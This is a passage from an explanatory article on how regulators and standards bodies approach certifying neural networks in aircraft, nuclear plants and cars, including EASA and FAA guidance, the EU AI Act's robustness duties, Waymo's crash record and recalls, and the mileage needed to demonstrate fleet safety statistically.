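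This is close to the conclusion of the argument for exclusion, but it applies only to levels A and B and is meant to be temporary. The line between B and C is consistent with how long testing would take, though EASA does not give that as its reason. To show with 95% confidence that failures are rarer than one in 100,000 hours, a tester needs about 300,000 hours without a failure, which 100 copies of a system could complete in four months. Showing that failures are rarer than one in 10 million hours would take 100 copies 34 years.

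At levels C and D, EASA asks for "learning assurance". Developers have to show that they have found and corrected errors in the learning process, and that the network performs well enough on new data and under disturbances. According to *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, 2025), they must define the conditions of use, document and check their data, and test the network on data they did not use for training. They must also show that moving the network from the training computers to the aircraft's hardware has not changed its behaviour. One objective is to provide a numerical bound on how well the network will generalise.

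The three engineers, from Leonardo, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace, also explain why code coverage, an established check on software, does not work for neural networks. Testers of conventional programs measure how much of the code their tests have run, because a branch that no test has reached may hide a fault. In a neural network, every neuron helps process every input, so a single test can achieve 100% coverage and reveal almost nothing.

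EASA expects that developers will not always be able to open the "AI black box" far enough, so it lets them deal with the remaining risk by monitoring the network's output and switching to a conventional backup. EASA calls this arrangement a safety net and may require it to be independent of the network. It is the same as the guard in the Simplex design. A safety net can make up only for gaps in explanation and learning assurance, not for gaps in the safety assessment or information security, so a developer with a good one still has to analyse deliberate attacks.

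EASA's text is less clear on whether a guard lets a developer use a less assured network in a more critical system, as in Sha's flight control example. EASA rules out lowering the assurance level of any item inside an "AI/ML constituent", meaning a learned model packaged with the conventional software that prepares its inputs and processes its outputs. A check by other software in the same package therefore cannot justify a lower level for the network. The wording seems to leave open whether an independent backup outside the package could. Bezzecchi and colleagues read the rule more strictly, and say a developer cannot justify a lower level by arguing that the network is only one part of a larger system. If they are right, EASA does not yet accept the main reply to step 4, that engineers can assure a system without assuring every component.

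Binding European rules are still some way off. In November 2025 EASA published its first regulatory proposal on AI, NPA 2025-07, and opened a three-month consultation. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence AI Consultation* (2025) describes it as the first part of a two-stage proposal, covering AI that assists people or works in a team with them. In June 2026 EASA (2026) released a draft third issue of its concept paper, which also covers advanced automation, where the human user may be remote or absent. Comments closed on 12 August.

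In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities in September, EASA (2026) stated that introducing AI cannot lower safety expectations. It also proposed a rule for software tools that follows the same reasoning as a guard. A tool may not need approval if someone fully and independently verifies its output, but it does if people rely on the output without such a check. EASA also warned that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough, and that the person needs a workable role, with training, alerts and a means of recovery.

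### One approved network in America

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started with individual projects rather than general guidance. Its 2024 roadmap for AI safety, which Bezzecchi and colleagues summarise, sets out principles instead of detailed requirements. The FAA wants to keep its existing methods wherever they work and to begin with low-criticality functions. It will first approve only "learned" systems, whose weights stay fixed after training. It will leave until later "learning" systems, which keep changing in service.

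Their main example is a network from Collins Aerospace, Cofer's employer, that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot. The network is compact and replaces an algorithm that needs much more computation. The function is at level D because the pilot decides whether to follow the advice. Collins gave the FAA a description of the network and its conditions of use, the training data and procedure, and test results. The two then agreed on how such evidence could satisfy the existing rules, and the FAA recorded the agreement in an approved "issue paper", its usual document for novel designs.

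An aviation authority has accepted a way to certify a neural network, but only for a function whose failure would be a minor nuisance. This shows that the certification process can accommodate a component nobody wrote by hand, but it is weak evidence that networks can be certified for functions whose failure could kill people. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) reports that researchers have gone one level further, showing that machine learning is compatible with conventional assurance up to level C for a few applications, such as classifying runway signs. The same paper cites a review of certification methods which found that none is sufficient at every level of criticality, because proofs, monitors and design restrictions each meet only some of the objectives.

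The FAA has also told industry which properties of a trained network it expects developers to specify and support with evidence. These include the expected error, the statistical confidence in the output, how completely the data cover the valid inputs, and "sensitivity", the change in output when the input changes slightly. Step 1 is about sensitivity, but the FAA treats it as a quantity to measure and limit, not a reason to refuse the component.

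### An unfinished standard and a finished one

Europe and America usually accept each other's aircraft certificates because both rely on the same technical standards, such as DO-178C for software. A joint committee of the standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE is writing an equivalent standard for machine learning, called ARP6983 in America and ED-324 in Europe. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the first edition will cover only levels C and D, because the committee has not agreed on guidance for A or B. The committee includes manufacturers and regulators, so EASA is not alone in its caution about the top levels.

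The standard is also late. In August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave a publication target of June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the committee's page, still lists ED-324 as a draft and now gives a target of 31 December 2026. The FAA objects that the draft concentrates on how developers build a network and pays too little attention to evaluating the finished product. DO-178C has the same emphasis on process, but it is based on decades of experience with conventional software, and no such record exists for networks.

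ASTM F3269 is a standard for guards that keep a complex function within safe limits during flight. It was first published in 2017 for unmanned aircraft and extended in 2021 to aircraft in general. The approach is essentially Simplex, so the complex function can be a neural network. The standard does not cover how to obtain trustworthy inputs for the guard if only another network can supply them.

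### Nuclear plants and road vehicles

Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation commissioned a study of AI from the safety consultancy Adelard. Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026) agrees with critics that AI applications generally lack a specification of what they should do, that their reasoning is opaque, and that there are limits to what testing can achieve. It recommends no ban, but advises engineers to analyse the whole system before the AI component and to base the safety argument on the wider system where that system can tolerate the component's unreliability.

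In its study, Adelard mostly considers networks that stop learning before deployment, because showing that every later change would be safe is probably infeasible. It also notes that many proposals concern plant design and maintenance, where people may more easily check the output before anyone relies on it. Robin Bloomfield co-founded Adelard, so the study's agreement with Bloomfield and Rushby is not independent support for their view. The study's findings do not bind the regulator.

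Two standards deal with road vehicles. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, extends the car industry's existing safety standards to components that use AI. It covers safety requirements, data, protective design and monitoring after release. UL 4600, first published in 2020, requires developers of autonomous products to write a safety case, which is a structured argument with evidence for each claim. It lists the subjects the case must address but does not set a maximum crash rate or prescribe a technology. A developer can therefore use a neural network for perception but must explain why the result is acceptably safe. The standard's principal author was Philip Koopman, who criticised reliance on accumulated mileage.

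Manufacturers in the United States do not need to meet either standard to sell a car. They certify their own vehicles against federal safety standards, which mostly cover brakes, lights, crash protection and the like. The federal regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), does not approve designs in advance. It collects crash reports, investigates defects and can order recalls. States can add their own conditions, and California requires permits for driverless testing and for carrying passengers. US car regulation therefore relies on correcting problems after they occur to an extent that aviation regulators would not accept.

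Bloomfield and Rushby consider this kind of learning by doing suitable for new technologies where society can accept some failures, but not for systems too important to fail. Driving already causes about three deaths in 10 million hours, based on 10 deaths per billion miles and an average speed of 30 miles an hour. The limit for catastrophic failures of an aircraft system is 300 times lower.

### A law that names adversarial examples

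Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires "high-risk" AI systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Where appropriate, developers must take measures against adversarial examples, which the article defines as "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake". These measures may prevent such attacks, detect them, respond to them or limit their effects.

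*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that machine-learning researchers use "robustness" for resistance to both attacks and ordinary disturbances. The Act instead covers attacks under cybersecurity and uses "robustness" for resilience to errors, faults and inconsistencies. It says that developers may achieve robustness through redundancy, including backup and fail-safe plans. The legislators therefore did not require a network that nobody can fool, and accepted that protection can come from the rest of the system.

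"Appropriate" is vague, and technical standards will supply much of the practical detail. *prEN 18282* (2026) is a draft European standard on the cybersecurity of AI systems. If the EU cites the finished version in its Official Journal, products that follow it will be presumed to meet the corresponding requirements of the Act.

The duties do not apply yet. Most rules for high-risk systems were due to start applying on 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027, according to the European Commission's November 2025 proposal to amend the Act. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date is for uses that the Act itself lists, such as safety components in the supply of electricity or water, and the later one is for AI in products that other EU safety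 laws cover.

The Act leaves aircraft and cars to their own safety laws, but the EU must take requirements such as Article 15 into account when it writes new rules under those laws. Article 15 will therefore affect aircraft and car makers only indirectly. EASA made its November 2025 proposal in response to this obligation, and says the proposal should maintain the current level of safety.

The table shows how much force each document has.

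| Document | Subject | Status in October 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EASA concept paper, Issue 2 | Learned functions in aviation | Guidance, which EASA can apply to individual projects |
| EASA's NPA 2025-07 | Detailed specifications for AI in aviation | Proposal |
| FAA roadmap | AI in aviation | Statement of strategy |
| ARP6983/ED-324 | Learned functions at levels C and D | Unfinished draft |
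| ASTM F3269 | Guards for aircraft | Voluntary standard |
| ISO/PAS 8800 and UL 4600 | AI in vehicles, autonomous products | Voluntary standards |
| Adelard's study | AI in nuclear operations | Advice to the regulator |
| AI Act, Article 15 | High-risk AI systems in the EU | Binding law, with duties from December 2027 or August 2028 |

Calling a standard "voluntary" can be misleading. DO-178C is formally only one way to satisfy the aviation authorities, but few developers would try another. If the FAA and EASA both accept ARP6983/ED-324, developers may treat it the same way.

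### Waymo's crash record

Driverless taxis provide the largest public record of neural networks in a system that can kill people. The peer-reviewed study *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, *Traffic Injury Prevention*, 2025) covers every mile that Waymo's cars had driven without a human driver up to the end of January 2025.

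They took Waymo's crashes from the reports that companies must file with NHTSA. For comparison, they estimated human crash rates from police reports and state mileage data, matching the type of vehicle, the type of road and the area. Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes with a suspected serious injury or worse. They had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 82% fewer that injured cyclists. The largest contribution came from collisions between vehicles at junctions:

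| Collisions between vehicles at junctions | Reduction | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| With any reported injury | 96% | 87% to 99% |
| With an airbag deployment | 91% | 76% to 98% |

The researchers divided the crashes into 11 types and found no type in which Waymo's cars did significantly worse than people.

Chance is not a plausible explanation for these large differences. But the researchers worked for Waymo, which also supplied the mileage figures. Outsiders can check the public crash reports more easily than they can check whether the comparison with human drivers is fair. For example, police never hear about some human crashes, while Waymo has to report even minor ones, which makes Waymo look worse, if anything. On the other hand, the human drivers include drunk people and people in old cars with poor brakes, so a passenger choosing between Waymo and a sober driver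 in a new car would want a different comparison.

A study by staff of Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re partly answers that objection. It compared liability claims over 25.3 million miles. Bodily injury claims were 92% less frequent for Waymo than for human drivers in general, and 90% less frequent than for drivers of the newest cars, so newer vehicles account for only a small part of the difference. Liability claims also mostly leave out crashes in which Waymo was not at fault. Because Waymo staff took part in this study too, it is not an independent check.

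In the cities and conditions where Waymo operates, its system as a whole has caused much less injury per mile than human drivers, although its neural networks presumably have adversarial examples like any others. This record is evidence against the prediction that a car with neural networks in its perception and planning must crash more often than people do.

It is less clear how much of this safety record is due to the protective layers. Waymo's cars also have several kinds of sensor, detailed maps and remote staff who can advise them, and they operate only in restricted areas. The company can keep them off the road in bad weather. A crash rate for the whole system doesn't show how much each of these contributes. To show what the onboard checker adds, Waymo would have to publish how often the checker overrides the driving model and estimate what would have happened without those overrides.

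### Recalls and investigations

The same fleet has made systematic mistakes that its layers did not catch. In May 2025 Waymo recalled the software of 1,212 cars because they could drive into chains, gates and similar barriers. The cars had done so at least 16 times between 2022 and late 2024, without injuring anyone. A person could easily see most of these barriers, and nobody had altered them.

In December 2025 Waymo issued another software recall, covering more than 3,000 cars, because they could drive past school buses stopped with their lights flashing. The school district in Austin, Texas, had reported further violations even after Waymo said it had updated the software. The NTSB opened an investigation in January 2026. A guard against collisions would probably not have helped, because a car can pass a school bus illegally when it is not about to hit anything. The danger is that a child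 will then step out. A guard can enforce a rule against passing stopped school buses only if its designers have thought to include one.

In the same month, a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries, and NHTSA opened an investigation. Waymo said the child had run out from behind a parked vehicle and the car had braked from 17 miles an hour to under 6 before the impact. If that account is right, the braking probably prevented a worse injury. The investigators also have to consider whether the car should have been driving more slowly near a school.

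NHTSA has also investigated Tesla's driver-assistance software, which relies on cameras and neural networks. The safeguard here is instead a human driver, who has to supervise the software. In October 2025 the agency opened an investigation of about 2.9 million Teslas after 58 reports of traffic violations, including cars that ran red lights or entered the wrong lane. An earlier investigation, from October 2024, concerns crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust. The reports include crashes that the supervising driver did not prevent.

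As the company or the agencies have described them, these cases arose from barriers, buses, traffic signals and weather, and none involved an adversarial input. This supports the view that ordinary failures have so far mattered more on the road than attacks. Attacks may still have happened, since a failed attack leaves no crash to investigate.

A recall of this sort usually means a software update, which a company can send to the whole fleet without bringing the cars to a workshop. Such quick correction is an advantage over human drivers, who have to learn the same lesson one at a time. Updates also mean that a fleet with a good record may now be running different software from the version it used when that record was compiled.

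### How many miles it takes

Injuries are frequent enough for a statistical comparison after tens of millions of miles. Deaths are not. People in the United States die in traffic at a rate of slightly more than 10 per billion miles, so take 10 as a round figure. If a driverless fleet were exactly as deadly as human drivers, and deaths occurred independently of one another, the probability of driving n miles without a death would be

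e^(−10n/1,000,000,000).

For 95% confidence that the fleet is no worse than people, a clean record of that length must have a probability of at most 5% at the human rate. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 and solving for n gives

n = 100,000,000 × ln 20 ≈ 300 million miles.

In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 study for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock calculated that autonomous vehicles would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their fatality rate is no higher than 10.9 deaths per billion miles. Any death would increase the required mileage.

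| Deaths during the test | Miles needed to show a rate below 10 per billion |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 300 million |
| 1 | 474 million |
| 2 | 630 million |
| 5 | 1.05 billion |

A company would need 600 million miles without a death to show that its fleet is at least twice as safe as human drivers, and three billion to show that it is ten times as safe.

Waymo's 200 million miles would not be enough to support the weakest of these claims even if no one had died. At the human rate of 10 deaths per billion miles, a fleet would average two deaths over that distance and would have none about 14% of the time. In fact, a person died in January 2025 when a speeding car in San Francisco ran into a line of stopped vehicles, one of which was an empty Waymo. The Waymo was not at fault, but the human rate includes deaths regardless of fault, so a fair comparison has to count such cases on both sides. Two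 deaths in 200 million miles would match the human rate, but the 95% confidence interval would run from about 1 to 36 per billion.

If serious injuries have fallen by 85%, deaths have probably fallen too, provided that driverless cars' crashes have roughly the same mix of severity as human crashes. That would be good reason to expect Waymo's cars to be safer than human drivers overall. But a car that avoids nearly all ordinary collisions might still have a few unusual failures that are much worse, such as the Cruise taxi's dragging of a pedestrian, which would count as only one event in a tally of injury crashes.

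The calculation also assumes that deaths occur independently, which may be false for a fleet running the same software. Suppose that a fleet drives 100 million miles a year, and that once in 20 years on average a flaw or an attack affects many cars on the same day and kills 50 people. That comes to 50 deaths in two billion miles, or 25 per billion, two and a half times the human rate. The chance that no such event happens during the first three years, while the fleet accumulates its 300 million miles, is about 86%. If the fleet caused no other deaths, it would therefore have an 86% chance of passing the 95% test despite being far more dangerous than human drivers. Evidence about such events accumulates slowly, over years of operation, and adding cars to the fleet would not speed this up.
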